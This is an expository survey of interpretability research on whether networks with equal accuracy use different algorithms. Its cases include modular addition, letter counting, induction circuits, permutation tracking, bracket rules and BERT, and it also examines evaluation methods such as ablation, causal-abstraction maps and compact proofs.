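| Too little data or too many errors | near 100% | about chance | stored answers only |

With strong weight decay, the network gives the true sum even for pairs whose training answer was wrong, so its training score is lower than its test score. Training accuracy alone would make this network look the worst of the three, although it is the only one that adds correctly throughout.

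The effect of weight decay depends on the set-up. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* reports similar experiments with 10% wrong answers and a smoother activation function. Without weight decay, the network stored everything and got none of the unseen pairs right. With a little weight decay, it learned the rule but still stored the wrong answers, and with somewhat more, it no longer stored them.

A network trained on many wrong answers can contain the rule even though it does badly on unseen pairs. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer ReLU networks on addition with p = 113 and made as many as 80% of the training answers wrong. They then found the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights and deleted every other frequency from all the neuron's weights. The altered network answered almost every unseen pair correctly. The deleted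 part, run as a network of its own, mostly reproduced the wrong training answers.

Liu and Lu chose the filter because they knew that addition uses waves, but the filter does not set the phases of those waves. In the networks they checked, the output phase was close to the sum of the two input phases, as the rule requires, so training rather than the filter must have produced that relation. When they replaced the ReLU with other functions after training, accuracy on unseen pairs stayed the same or improved, and the networks repeated fewer of the wrong answers.

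Liu and Lu found that deleting whole neurons worked much less well than filtering frequencies, so the rule and the stored answers must share some neurons. Doshi and colleagues found a cleaner division in networks that squared each neuron's input instead of using a ReLU. The two solutions are therefore easier to separate in some networks than in others, and searching only for separate neurons may miss one of them.

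Early in training, Liu and Lu's networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the correct ones. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* traces this to coincidences between examples. Two different pairs with the same first number never have the same answer in correct addition, but they sometimes do when answers are random, and training then adjusts the same weights in the same direction for both pairs. With 10% noise and the whole table used for training, a wrongly labelled pair shares its answer and one of its numbers with about two other pairs on average, compared with about 0.2 for a correctly labelled pair. The order in which a network fits its examples therefore doesn't reliably show which of them follow the rule.

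### What a test on unseen sums settles

A network that has only stored its training set can't get a near-perfect score on unseen sums. A middling score is harder to interpret, because some partial solutions do much better than guessing. Merrill and colleagues found that, even before grokking, transformers trained on addition got about as many unseen pairs right as they would have by swapping the two numbers and looking up the answer in the training set. On division, where the order matters, accuracy before grokking was close to zero.

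On Zhong and colleagues' task, a network that stored its training pairs and guessed the rest would get under 2% of the test pairs right. If it also treated a + b and b + a as the same question, it would get about 79%. A fairer test would hold out both orders of a pair together.

A perfect score on unseen sums does not rule out stored answers. Doshi and colleagues' network did almost perfectly on unseen pairs but was wrong on about a sixth of the whole table, and all the stored errors were on pairs it had trained on. Finding such errors requires testing the network on its training questions and comparing its answers with the correct ones rather than with the training labels, which contain the same mistakes.

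If the training labels are all correct, even the complete table won't reveal memorisation, because the stored answers match the rule on every training pair. Doshi and colleagues found that a stored part can also remain while having little effect on the network's answers. When they added batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output, the neurons with irregular weights remained, but their outputs had much less influence. In Nanda and colleagues' finished network, deleting everything except the waves at the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so something in the network was still interfering slightly with the rule. This could be imprecision in how the network computes the waves rather than leftover memory.

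A network that memorised can also do well on held-out questions if they reduce to examples from its training set. Ootani built a system for ab + cd modulo 10 from two networks, one trained to multiply and one to add, each on 80 of its 100 possible pairs. With weight decay at 0.1, the system averaged 89% on held-out combinations of four numbers. But most of these combinations led to additions that were in the adding network's training set. For one seed, the system scored 97% when the final addition was in that set and 10% when it was not. For another seed, whose adding network had learned the rule, the scores were 98% and 99%.

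## Does this happen on other tasks, and when does the hidden difference show?

Researchers have found networks that score the same but use different mechanisms on several other tasks, including counting letters, copying from context, tracking rearrangements and checking brackets. Unlike modular addition, most of these tasks have too many possible inputs to test them all, so networks with the same score may still disagree on untested inputs.

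### Counting letters

In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained networks to output, for each letter in a sequence, how many times that letter appears in the sequence. For A B D D B B, the correct output is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3, because A appears once, B three times and D twice. Their main experiments used ten-letter sequences and an alphabet of 32 letters. Each network had one attention head followed by one layer of ReLU neurons. The researchers worked out two ways such a network can count.

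In relation-based counting, attention compares the letter at one position with every letter in the sequence. Suppose the sequence begins with a special marker, and attention weights the marker and each matching letter equally, with almost no weight on the other letters. Attention weights add up to 1, so the marker's share is 1/2 if the letter appears once, 1/3 if it appears twice and 1/4 if it appears three times. The marker's share therefore determines the count, and a single ReLU neuron is enough to pass it on.

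In inventory-based counting, attention mixes all the letters in equal proportions without comparing them. For the sequence A B D D B B, the mixture is 1/6 A, 3/6 B and 2/6 D. At a position that holds a B, the network adds this mixture to the B already there, which makes 1.5 B. The ReLU layer has one neuron for each letter of the alphabet. Each neuron subtracts 1 from the amount of its own letter and outputs zero if the result is negative. B's neuron outputs 0.5, while the neurons for A and D output zero. Multiplying 0.5 by the sequence length, 6, gives the count, 3.

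The form of attention and the number of ReLU neurons determine which method a network can use. With constant attention, a network cannot compare letters, so it has to keep an inventory, which takes at least 32 neurons. With ordinary attention and a start marker, it can compare letters and needs only one neuron. Without the marker, ordinary attention can still give matching letters more weight, but the weights always add up to 1, so any signal that all the letters share arrives at the same strength whatever the count. These networks came close to 100% accuracy only when they had enough neurons for an inventory. Networks without the softmax, the step that makes the weights add up to 1, counted almost perfectly with one neuron and no marker.

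Behrens and colleagues looked closely at three trained networks. The relation-based one had only two ReLU neurons and scored 99.9%, while the two inventory-based ones had 32 and 64 neurons and scored 99.47% and 100%. The relation-based network was the best of their two-neuron runs, so these scores show how well each method can work rather than how well it usually does.

To tell the methods apart, the researchers fed artificial mixtures of embeddings straight into the ReLU layer. In the relation-based network, the predicted count depended on how much marker the mixture contained, not on which letters came with it. In the other two networks, the count depended mainly on the amount of the letter at the current position. The relation-based network departed from the idealised procedure by giving matching letters less attention than other letters, but the marker's share still tracked the count.

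Behrens and colleagues did not look for sequences on which the two methods give different answers. Exact versions of both methods give the right answer for every ten-letter sequence, so any disagreement would have to come from imperfections in the trained networks.

It is also unclear which method a network learns when it has room for both. The researchers examined the directions to which the ReLU layer responds most strongly. In networks that can only keep an inventory, 32 directions stood out, one for each letter. In networks that can use either method, one direction was often much stronger than the rest, as relation-based counting would require, but the strength also dropped slightly after the 32nd direction, so these networks may combine the two methods.

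### Copying from context

A network that reads "A K, C P, D M, C" can predict P by finding the earlier C and copying the token that followed it. Researchers call this induction, and transformers usually do it with two attention heads in different layers. The first head records at each position which token came before it, so the position that holds P also stores "preceded by C". The second head, at the final C, finds the position with that record and copies its token.

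In a three-layer transformer with one head per layer, this circuit can occupy layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. These are three different circuits for the same algorithm. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) asked what determines which pair of layers is used.

They simplified training so that only seven numbers could change, each setting the strength of one step in one or more of the circuits. Five started at zero, and the other two started at random values between 0 and 0.6. One of those two let the second layer search the first layer's records, a step in the layer 1–2 circuit, and the other let the third layer search the second layer's records, a step in the layer 2–3 circuit. The researchers trained several thousand of these networks and recorded which circuit each one ended up using.

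The layer 2–3 circuit tended to win when its own step started out strong. But the layer 1–3 circuit did better when the layer 1–2 step, which it does not use, started out strong. The layer 1–2 circuit seemed to need both steps to start out strong. Musat and colleagues suggest that the circuits starting in layer 1 help each other because they share their first step, while the layer 2–3 circuit competes with both. A strong start for the layer 2–3 circuit could then help the layer 1–2 circuit indirectly, by holding back the layer 1–3 circuit.

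The researchers used ablation to identify the winning circuit. They made three versions of each trained network, each keeping only one of the circuits, and chose the version with the lowest loss. Testing the intact networks on more sequences would not have helped, because exact versions of the three circuits all copy the same token on any given sequence. The networks performed similarly partly by design, since training stopped once the loss fell below 0.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 61% for the correct token.

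Where a circuit forms can also vary when training is less restricted. Musat and colleagues trained two five-layer networks on a harder task with two look-ups, where the second look-up searches for the token found by the first. The networks scored 93.8% and 90.6%. The main steps of the circuit were in layers 1, 3 and 4 of one network and in layers 1, 2 and 3 of the other.

A network can also sometimes give the same answer as induction by using a different algorithm. Induction copies the token that followed C earlier in the context. But if C is followed by P in most of the training data, the network can store that pair in its weights and ignore the context. Both methods answer P when the context contains "C P", but when it contains "C M", copying gives M and memory gives P. If a token is too rare for the network to have memorised what usually follows it, only copying works.

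Musat and colleagues show mathematically that memorising common pairs can delay learning to copy from the context. Once a network has firmly stored these pairs, it answers most questions correctly, and those questions no longer provide a training signal for the induction circuit. If f is the share of questions about rare tokens, and v is the share of the remaining questions in which a common token has an unusual partner, the signal shrinks to about f + (1 − f)v of its original strength, or 19% when both shares are 10%. Including the relevant pair twice in a long context, instead of once, roughly doubles the signal.

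One of their two-layer networks had learned both methods. It scored 77% on questions that only copying could answer and 22% on questions that only memory could answer. With only the memory part left, its score on the memory questions rose to 99% and its score on the copying questions fell to 1%. The network had therefore stored the pairs almost perfectly, but something else, presumably the copying circuit, usually overrode them.

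### Tracking rearrangements

The networks in the earlier dispute about permutations combined two rearrangements. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) gave much larger networks sequences of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, and trained them to output the order of the objects after each one. Many of these networks were versions of GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models already trained on ordinary text, and the default one had about 160 million weights.

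Li, Guo and Andreas found two procedures, both of which combine neighbouring rearrangements. The first layer combines them in pairs, the next combines the pairs into groups of four, and so on, so seven rounds are enough for 100 rearrangements. This works because the grouping doesn't affect the result as long as the order stays the same. They call this method the associative algorithm.

The other procedure, which the researchers call the parity-associative algorithm, first finds the parity of the final order. Any rearrangement can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd, which is always the same for a given rearrangement. To find the parity of the final order, a network only has to check whether the sequence contains an even or odd number of odd rearrangements, which takes a few layers whatever the length. Parity rules out half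 of the possible orders, leaving three out of six for three objects and 60 out of 120 for five. The network then finds the right one by combining neighbours, as in the associative algorithm.

Several signs inside the networks distinguish the two algorithms. For example, in the early layers of networks that use parity, some attention heads attend almost entirely to odd rearrangements. Li, Guo and Andreas found no such heads in networks that use the other algorithm. They note that a network following either algorithm must show that algorithm's signs, but that the signs don't prove the network follows it exactly.

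Both kinds of network are almost perfect up to some length, usually close to the longest they trained on, and then their accuracy drops steeply. Associative networks generally stay accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative networks do. Associative networks start to get the order and its parity wrong at the same length. Parity-associative networks start to get the order wrong first, so over a range of lengths they give a wrong order with the right parity. With three objects, guessing among the orders with the right parity would be correct a third of the time, compared with a sixth for guessing among all the orders.

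The starting weights and the design had the most influence on which algorithm a network learned:

| Starting point | Algorithm learned |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, with or without earlier training on text | about half of each |
| Pythia, already trained on text | mostly associative |
| Pythia, random starting weights | mostly parity-associative |
| Random weights, then practice on artificial documents with recurring topics | always associative |
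| Random weights, then practice on parity alone | parity-associative |

The number of weights had little effect, but the order of the training examples could change the outcome even when everything else stayed the same. The network also learned to predict the next word in artificial documents that used rearrangements as their words. Practice on random sequences made no difference, so the documents' effect came from their content rather than from the extra training.

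The researchers classified most of the networks in these comparisons by how well they handled different lengths after 10,000 training steps, instead of examining each one internally. The proportions therefore rely on the link the researchers found between this ability and the algorithm used in the networks they studied more closely.

In another experiment, Li, Guo and Andreas trained five GPT-2 networks on gradually longer sequences. After training on the first 25 rearrangements, all five gave the right order and parity every time at that length, so an accuracy test at 25 would not have distinguished them. When training moved on to sequences of 50, only two networks succeeded at the new length. Those two turned out to be associative, and the other three were parity-associative.

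### Brackets and questions

Both permutation algorithms are correct, but trained networks carry them out imperfectly. Networks can also learn different rules that agree on all the training data. In that case, unusual inputs expose the difference even if each network follows its rule perfectly.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. One possible rule, counting, accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A stricter rule, nesting, also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. Both rules accept `(())` and reject `((((`. But `())(` has two brackets of each kind, so the counting rule accepts it, while the nesting rule rejects it because the third bracket has nothing to close.

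The training data contained no strings like `)(`. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings they had not seen. The researchers then tested them out of distribution, on 1,000 strings where the counting rule and the nesting rule disagree. Rejecting a string counted as correct, so a network that follows the counting rule scores 0% and one that follows the nesting rule scores 100%. Sixty-six networks scored exactly 0%, and 28 scored at least 90%. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the examples could move the score by more than 90 percentage points.

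Another 18 networks scored about 55%. Their individual answers showed that they accepted any string that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest, so the score did not reflect a half-learned nesting rule. They cannot have used this first-bracket rule on ordinary strings, because it gives the wrong answer for about half of those that should be rejected. The researchers suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. A network's behaviour on an out-of-distribution test may therefore not show how it treats ordinary inputs.

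Li, Kaufmann and colleagues tried to predict the outcome using only ordinary strings. They looked for attention heads whose attention at the end of a string distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the unusual strings. However, only 68% of the networks that rejected most of these strings had such a head.

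On networks left out when fitting the predictors, they measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing would score 0.5. The attention heads scored 0.85, and the training settings alone scored 0.95. The heads did better than the settings, 0.73 to 0.54, on networks trained with a combination of depth and weight decay absent from the fitting data.

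The researchers repeated the study with 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network should move the main auxiliary, "does", to the front, but one that has learned to move the first auxiliary would move "doesn't". Both rules fit the training sentences, and all the networks were perfect on ordinary test sentences. Among networks with a head that attended to the main auxiliary, about 76% usually chose the correct verb in sentences where the rules give different answers. The published figures imply that about two thirds of all 79 networks did so, which makes this result less impressive than the bracket result.

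An attention head can predict a network's behaviour without causing it. When Li, Kaufmann and colleagues made all attention in the bracket networks uniform, accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on the unusual strings often changed a lot. Researchers who test only ordinary inputs can therefore miss the damage. Both types of head were associated with nesting, but removing the attention pattern made networks follow the nesting rule less for one type and more for the other, more common type. In the question networks, removing the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

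The study needed hundreds of networks and two rules the researchers knew in advance. Predicting failures without that knowledge is much harder, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that detecting generalisation failures is still a significant challenge for interpretability.

### One hundred copies of BERT

Researchers had seen this kind of split in a language model several years earlier. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, which Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started with the same BERT weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

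On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Pairs of copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples on average, and all 100 copies answered 6,526 of the 9,815 examples correctly.

The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, which is designed to detect networks that rely on shared words instead of grammar. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that relies only on shared words will wrongly classify the second sentence as implied by the first. On examples that swap subject and object like this, the copies scored between 0% and 66%, averaging 19%. Guessing would score 50%. When relying on shared words gave the right answer, every copy scored at least 93%.

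McCoy and colleagues inferred from these scores that the copies had learned different representations of grammar, but they did not examine the networks' internal steps. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later found that the weights of the copies that did well on the shared-word examples lie in a separate basin from the weights of those that did badly. Roughly speaking, one copy's weights can be changed gradually into another's without the loss rising much on the way if both copies are in the same basin, but not if they are in different basins. This makes it more likely that the two groups differ in kind, but it does not identify the algorithm either group uses.

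McCoy and colleagues also cite earlier examples with artificial tasks. In one, Weber and colleagues trained 50 networks to replace symbols. All scored above 99% on the standard test, but their scores on one set of unusual inputs ranged from nearly zero to over 90%. The BERT result extended this finding to ordinary English sentences that nobody had selected to leave the rule ambiguous.

### What exposes each difference

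The table sorts these cases, and the main ones from modular addition, by what makes the difference visible in a network's answers.

| Difference | Unusual inputs | Damage or further training |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect clock and perfect pizza | cannot expose it | exposes it when only one circle is left |
| Larger and smaller circuits for addition | cannot expose it if both are perfect | exposes it through neuron deletion or training on subtraction |
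| Comparing letters and keeping an inventory | cannot expose it in exact versions | not tested |
| Induction circuits in different layers | cannot expose it in exact versions | exposes it when only one circuit is left |
| Stored training answers and the addition rule | expose it, if the sums are new | exposes it when one part is removed |
| Memorised pairs and copying | expose it, if a familiar token has a new partner | exposes it when one part is removed |
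| Associative and parity-associative tracking | expose it, if the sequences are long enough | exposes it in training on longer sequences |
| Counting and nesting brackets | expose it, if the counts match but the order is wrong | barely affects ordinary strings |
| BERT copies | expose it, if shared words are misleading | not tested |

In the first four rows, exact versions of the rival mechanisms compute the same function, so their answers can differ only if the trained networks are imperfect. Otherwise, telling them apart takes other evidence, such as the networks' logits, their internal activity or the effects of altering them. In the last five rows, the networks compute different functions, or differ in how far they can apply the same one. An input that reveals the difference exists in each case, but someone has to think of it. Longer sequences were an obvious thing to try, but researchers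 had to know both rules to design the bracket test.

The boundary between these groups depends on which inputs the task allows. If the permutation task had stopped at 25 steps, researchers could not have told the five GPT-2 networks apart by their answers. They would have had to look inside the networks or train them further.

### Where networks converge

Some combinations of design and training reliably produced one outcome. All 60 one-layer bracket networks trained with weight decay learned to count. All 30 two-layer networks trained with the stronger of two weight decay settings favoured nesting. Every LSTM, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, also favoured nesting. The number of attention heads per layer, which Li, Kaufmann and colleagues call width, had no significant effect.

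The convergence in these studies comes from the design and training more than from the task. A network with constant attention cannot compare letters, so it always needs an inventory to count them, but other designs can do the same task in another way. In the permutation study, every network with an identifiable method combined neighbouring rearrangements, and the researchers found no evidence of any network working through the sequence one step at a time. But some networks used parity and others did not.

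Networks can also converge on a mistake. On one group of HANS examples, in which the first sentence is passive, no BERT copy scored above 4%. Given "The senators were helped by the managers", the copies almost always accepted "The senators helped the managers".

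## Which tests can reveal a network's algorithm, and how far can they be trusted?

Researchers can use six kinds of evidence about a network's algorithm. In order of increasing access required, these are answers, logits, gradients, activations, ablation and weights. A member of the public may see only a model's answers, while its developer can read every weight. More access helps researchers rule out more candidate explanations, but even complete access can leave several possible.

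### From answers to weights

Testing a network on new sums can show that it did more than memorize its training examples, and testing one on well-chosen strings can show whether it counts brackets or checks their nesting. But if a network always answers modular addition problems correctly, its answers can't show whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

A network's logits sometimes reveal its algorithm. If the correct answer's logit shrinks when the two inputs are nearly opposite on a circle, the network is probably not a clock. Distance irrelevance is a score that measures this pattern. The absence of the pattern is weaker evidence that the network is a clock. From the logits alone, one would have taken the main network of Yip and colleagues for a clock, even though its attention was constant.

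Calculating gradients usually requires the weights. High gradient symmetricity rules out the clock algorithm, but it would not reveal a stored table in a network that adds its embeddings first.

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. Model B was the original example of a clock, but the inputs to one group of its neurons formed a disc, whereas a clock would have produced a circle. But a network may not use everything its activations contain. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers trained probes, mostly between 2016 and 2019. Probes are small classifiers that read a property, such as a word's grammatical category, from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it.

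Ablation tests whether a network uses a part by deleting it. In the network that had learned both the addition rule and 1,600 wrong answers, deleting one group of neurons removed the errors and deleting the other removed the rule. Restricted and excluded loss apply the same idea to waves in the logits. Ablation can miss a part that has a duplicate, since the duplicate keeps working. It can also miss a part that matters only on unusual inputs, as the attention patterns in the bracket networks do.

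A network's weights determine everything it will do, so in principle someone who has them can find any difference between two networks. Analysing the weights showed how the pizza algorithm's ReLU layer doubles an angle. Before that, researchers had established the doubling only by running the layer on every input. But a list of 210,000 weights doesn't by itself explain how a network works, and two very different lists can carry out the same procedure.

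The kinds of evidence can also conflict, as Model B's activations and gradients did.

### One tiny network with 45,000 explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether full access to a network leaves only one explanation of how it works. They trained a network on XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit.

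An explanation had to include both an algorithm, here a combination of logic gates such as AND and OR, and the neurons that carry it out. Researchers usually look for such an explanation in one of two ways.

Some tests start with a circuit and then interpret it. The circuit passes if, on its own, it gives the same answers as the full network. The interpretation passes if it divides each neuron's activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1, and its logic gates then give the right value at every step. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the network perfectly. These had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

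Others start with an algorithm and look for neurons that hold its intermediate values. They test candidate neurons with an interchange intervention. Suppose the algorithm computes XOR by calculating OR and AND, then answering 1 only if OR is 1 and AND is 0. For the input (0, 1), OR is 1 and AND is 0, so the answer is 1. For (1, 1), AND is 1. The researcher runs the network on both inputs and copies the activations that supposedly hold AND from the second run into the first. If the network follows the algorithm, its answer to (0, 1) should change to 0. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's answer under the same swap. Méloux and colleagues tested two XOR algorithms on the same network and found 159 ways to assign their intermediate values to neurons with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

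Two readings of the same network can both pass a test. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two binary inputs, so it is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if only 0 counts as false, and an AND gate if 0 and 1 both do. In a circuit with two such neurons, either one can be read as the OR and the other as the AND, and both readings give the correct output for XOR.

The totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues counted the same algorithm in different neurons as a different explanation, and counted a circuit with a superfluous connection separately from the same circuit without it. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise they added, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. These caveats don't account as easily for the perfect scores that two different algorithms received.

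Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the trained networks had exactly one interpretation. A bigger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates. A network trained on more tasks may therefore have fewer valid explanations, though these experiments are too small to show how far this holds.

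### Alignment maps that do the network's work

Networks often spread one variable across many neurons, which makes it hard to swap. In these cases, researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. They make the swap in the new list and convert the result back into activations. They train the map so that as many swaps as possible have the effect the algorithm predicts.

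This approach comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a description of a more detailed system. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the usual test becomes empty if the map can be any reversible function. Some map will then match any algorithm for a task to any network, under five assumptions:

- The inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
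- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some set of activations that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the proof works because activations that differ for every input can identify the input. A flexible enough map can use them to look up the value the algorithm would have at that point. After the swap, it can choose activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. The map itself is then carrying out the algorithm, so a perfect score is no evidence of how the network gets its answers.

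The assumption that different inputs produce distinct activations can fail. In the modular addition networks that add two embeddings from a shared list, 8 + 6 and 6 + 8 produce identical activations. No map from these activations could recover which number came first, so none could match the network to an algorithm that keeps track of the order.

Sutter and colleagues also trained maps in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. Their candidate algorithm checks whether the two names come in the same order both times, then picks a name accordingly. They used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights, and only the two largest learned the task. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly, but the match was weaker for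 the two smallest models after training. An untrained model cannot be using the algorithm to complete sentences, so the map must have supplied the algorithm.

The maps sometimes failed. On another task, a network had to compare two pairs of inputs and decide whether both pairs matched or neither did. The researchers tested an algorithm that first copies one input unchanged. Accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, although the information seemed to be present in the activations. They suspect that even their most flexible map was not flexible enough. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it.

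### Restricting the maps and testing new inputs

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate a layer's coordinates but not bend them. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability, whereas the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also have learned part of the task.

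A linear restriction also assumes that networks store information linearly. It suits the circles in modular addition, because each circle lies in a plane that a rotation can separate from the rest. But the angle on the circle is not a linear function of the coordinates, so an algorithm described in terms of angles fits less directly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, and know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

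Another reply is to test the map on new inputs. The maps in the naming task worked on unseen sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set. New inputs can therefore expose a map that has memorised facts about particular names, much as they expose a network that has memorised sums. The inputs must differ enough from the training data, though, and those in the ordinary test set did not, because they reused the same names.

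Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out, or checking it against several criteria at once. In their experiments, looking for the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that lets them do so. That would not satisfy someone asking whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm, unless the two explanations make different predictions.

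### Turning an explanation into a proof

A more demanding test is a compact proof, in which a program uses an explanation and a network's weights to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy, preferably with much less work than running every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to grade explanations found by other methods. A guaranteed minimum close to the network's actual accuracy indicates that the explanation is accurate, and a short calculation indicates that it is simple.

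In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed the method on transformers with one attention head and no ReLU layer that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 of these transformers with different seeds, and average accuracy was 99.92%. They found that each network attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so most of what the network copies usually comes from the largest number.

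The table compares three kinds of proof, averaged over the networks.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the attention and copying paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

Running every input requires no understanding of the network, since it would give the same guarantee for a stored table. The shorter proofs work only because the explanation lets the program skip most inputs. The drop from 99.9% to 70.2% comes from parts of the network that the explanation does not fully describe.

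Compact proofs resemble ablation, but they cover the worst case. Ablation might set an unexplained part of the network to zero or to its average value. When Gross and colleagues set to zero the part of attention that depends on a number's position, accuracy barely changed, from 99.92% to 99.93%. A compact proof must allow for the values of the unexplained parts that would do the most damage, so an explanation that omits something important cannot pass because of a lucky choice of replacement value.

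This strictness also makes guarantees weak. Small unexplained errors in different parts of a network often cancel out, but researchers have to assume they add up unless they can prove otherwise. Gross and colleagues consider this a central obstacle to using the method on larger networks. The strength of a guarantee also depends on the mathematics used in the proof. Without one technique for bounding sums, the 70.2% guarantee fell to 34.9% for about the same amount of work, so a weak guarantee may reflect a weak proof rather than a wrong explanation.

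Wu and colleagues used the method to compare two explanations of the networks that combine permutations. They wrote one proof based on cosets and another based on their own explanation. Each proof builds an idealised version of the network, calculates its smallest margin for each pair of inputs, and checks whether the real logits could differ from the ideal ones by enough to change the answer. For one network, the proof based on their explanation guaranteed 100% accuracy and the proof based on cosets guaranteed 0%. The network does contain cosets, so the 0% means that they were not enough to support this proof, not that the coset explanation is false.

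Yip and colleagues' account of the pizza as numerical integration also passed such a check, though not by much. For the circles that the account fitted well, they could typically prove that the error was at most 40% of the integral's size, compared with 85% from a naive calculation. The explanation therefore lowered the provable limit, but that limit was still far above the measured errors in these circles, which were all below 10%.

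Even a tight guarantee about the network's accuracy would not show that an explanation is the only one possible, because a rival explanation might support an equally good guarantee.

### Comparing two networks without naming their algorithms

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a score called congruity for judging whether two networks use the same algorithm without working out what that algorithm is.

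One test assumes that changing an unimportant part of a network leaves its algorithm unchanged. Researchers can alter such parts to make many variants of each network. If networks A and B use different algorithms, A's activations should resemble those of its own variants more than they resemble B's. If the algorithms are the same, B's activations should resemble A's about as much as those of A's variants do.

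To measure how close two networks are, Sun and Toneva check how well a linear function of one network's activations predicts the other's, and vice versa. Each round of the procedure makes two comparisons. One asks whether A is at least as close to its own variant as to B, and the other asks the same about B. If s is the number of times the answer is yes in n rounds, then:

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

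Ten rounds give twenty comparisons. If a network's own variant wins all twenty, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. If it wins ten, as it would by chance, congruity is 1. If it wins fifteen, congruity is 0.5.

Sun and Toneva first tested the score on networks whose algorithms they had chosen. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it:

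| Family | Algorithm |
|---|---|
| Sorting | Sort the list, subtract neighbouring numbers, and check that all the differences are equal |
| Sorting | Sort in descending order, add each number's position, and check that all the results are equal |
| Sorting | Sort, interleave the list with its reverse, add neighbouring numbers, and check that all the sums are equal |
| Sorting | Sort, and check that odd and even numbers alternate |
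| Counting | Check for two equal numbers, add neighbouring values, and check that all the sums are equal |
| Counting | Replace each number with the count of smaller numbers, and check for repeats |

They wrote each algorithm in a programming language designed for transformers and converted it into a working network. They then trained 100 more networks to follow the same intermediate steps. These had two to six layers, two to eight attention heads and vectors of 32 to 2,048 numbers. All 600 networks scored above 96%, so accuracy did little to distinguish them. Unusual inputs might still have distinguished some of them. For example, the first sorting algorithm, as described, would also accept a list of ten identical numbers, because all the differences are zero.

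Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, despite their different sizes. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting family and 0.01 between the sorting and counting families. The intermediate value of 0.43 makes sense because the four sorting algorithms share their first step and then diverge. It also suggests that congruity can measure how much two algorithms have in common, which would be useful in the dispute about clocks and pizzas, but Sun and Toneva did not test it on those networks.

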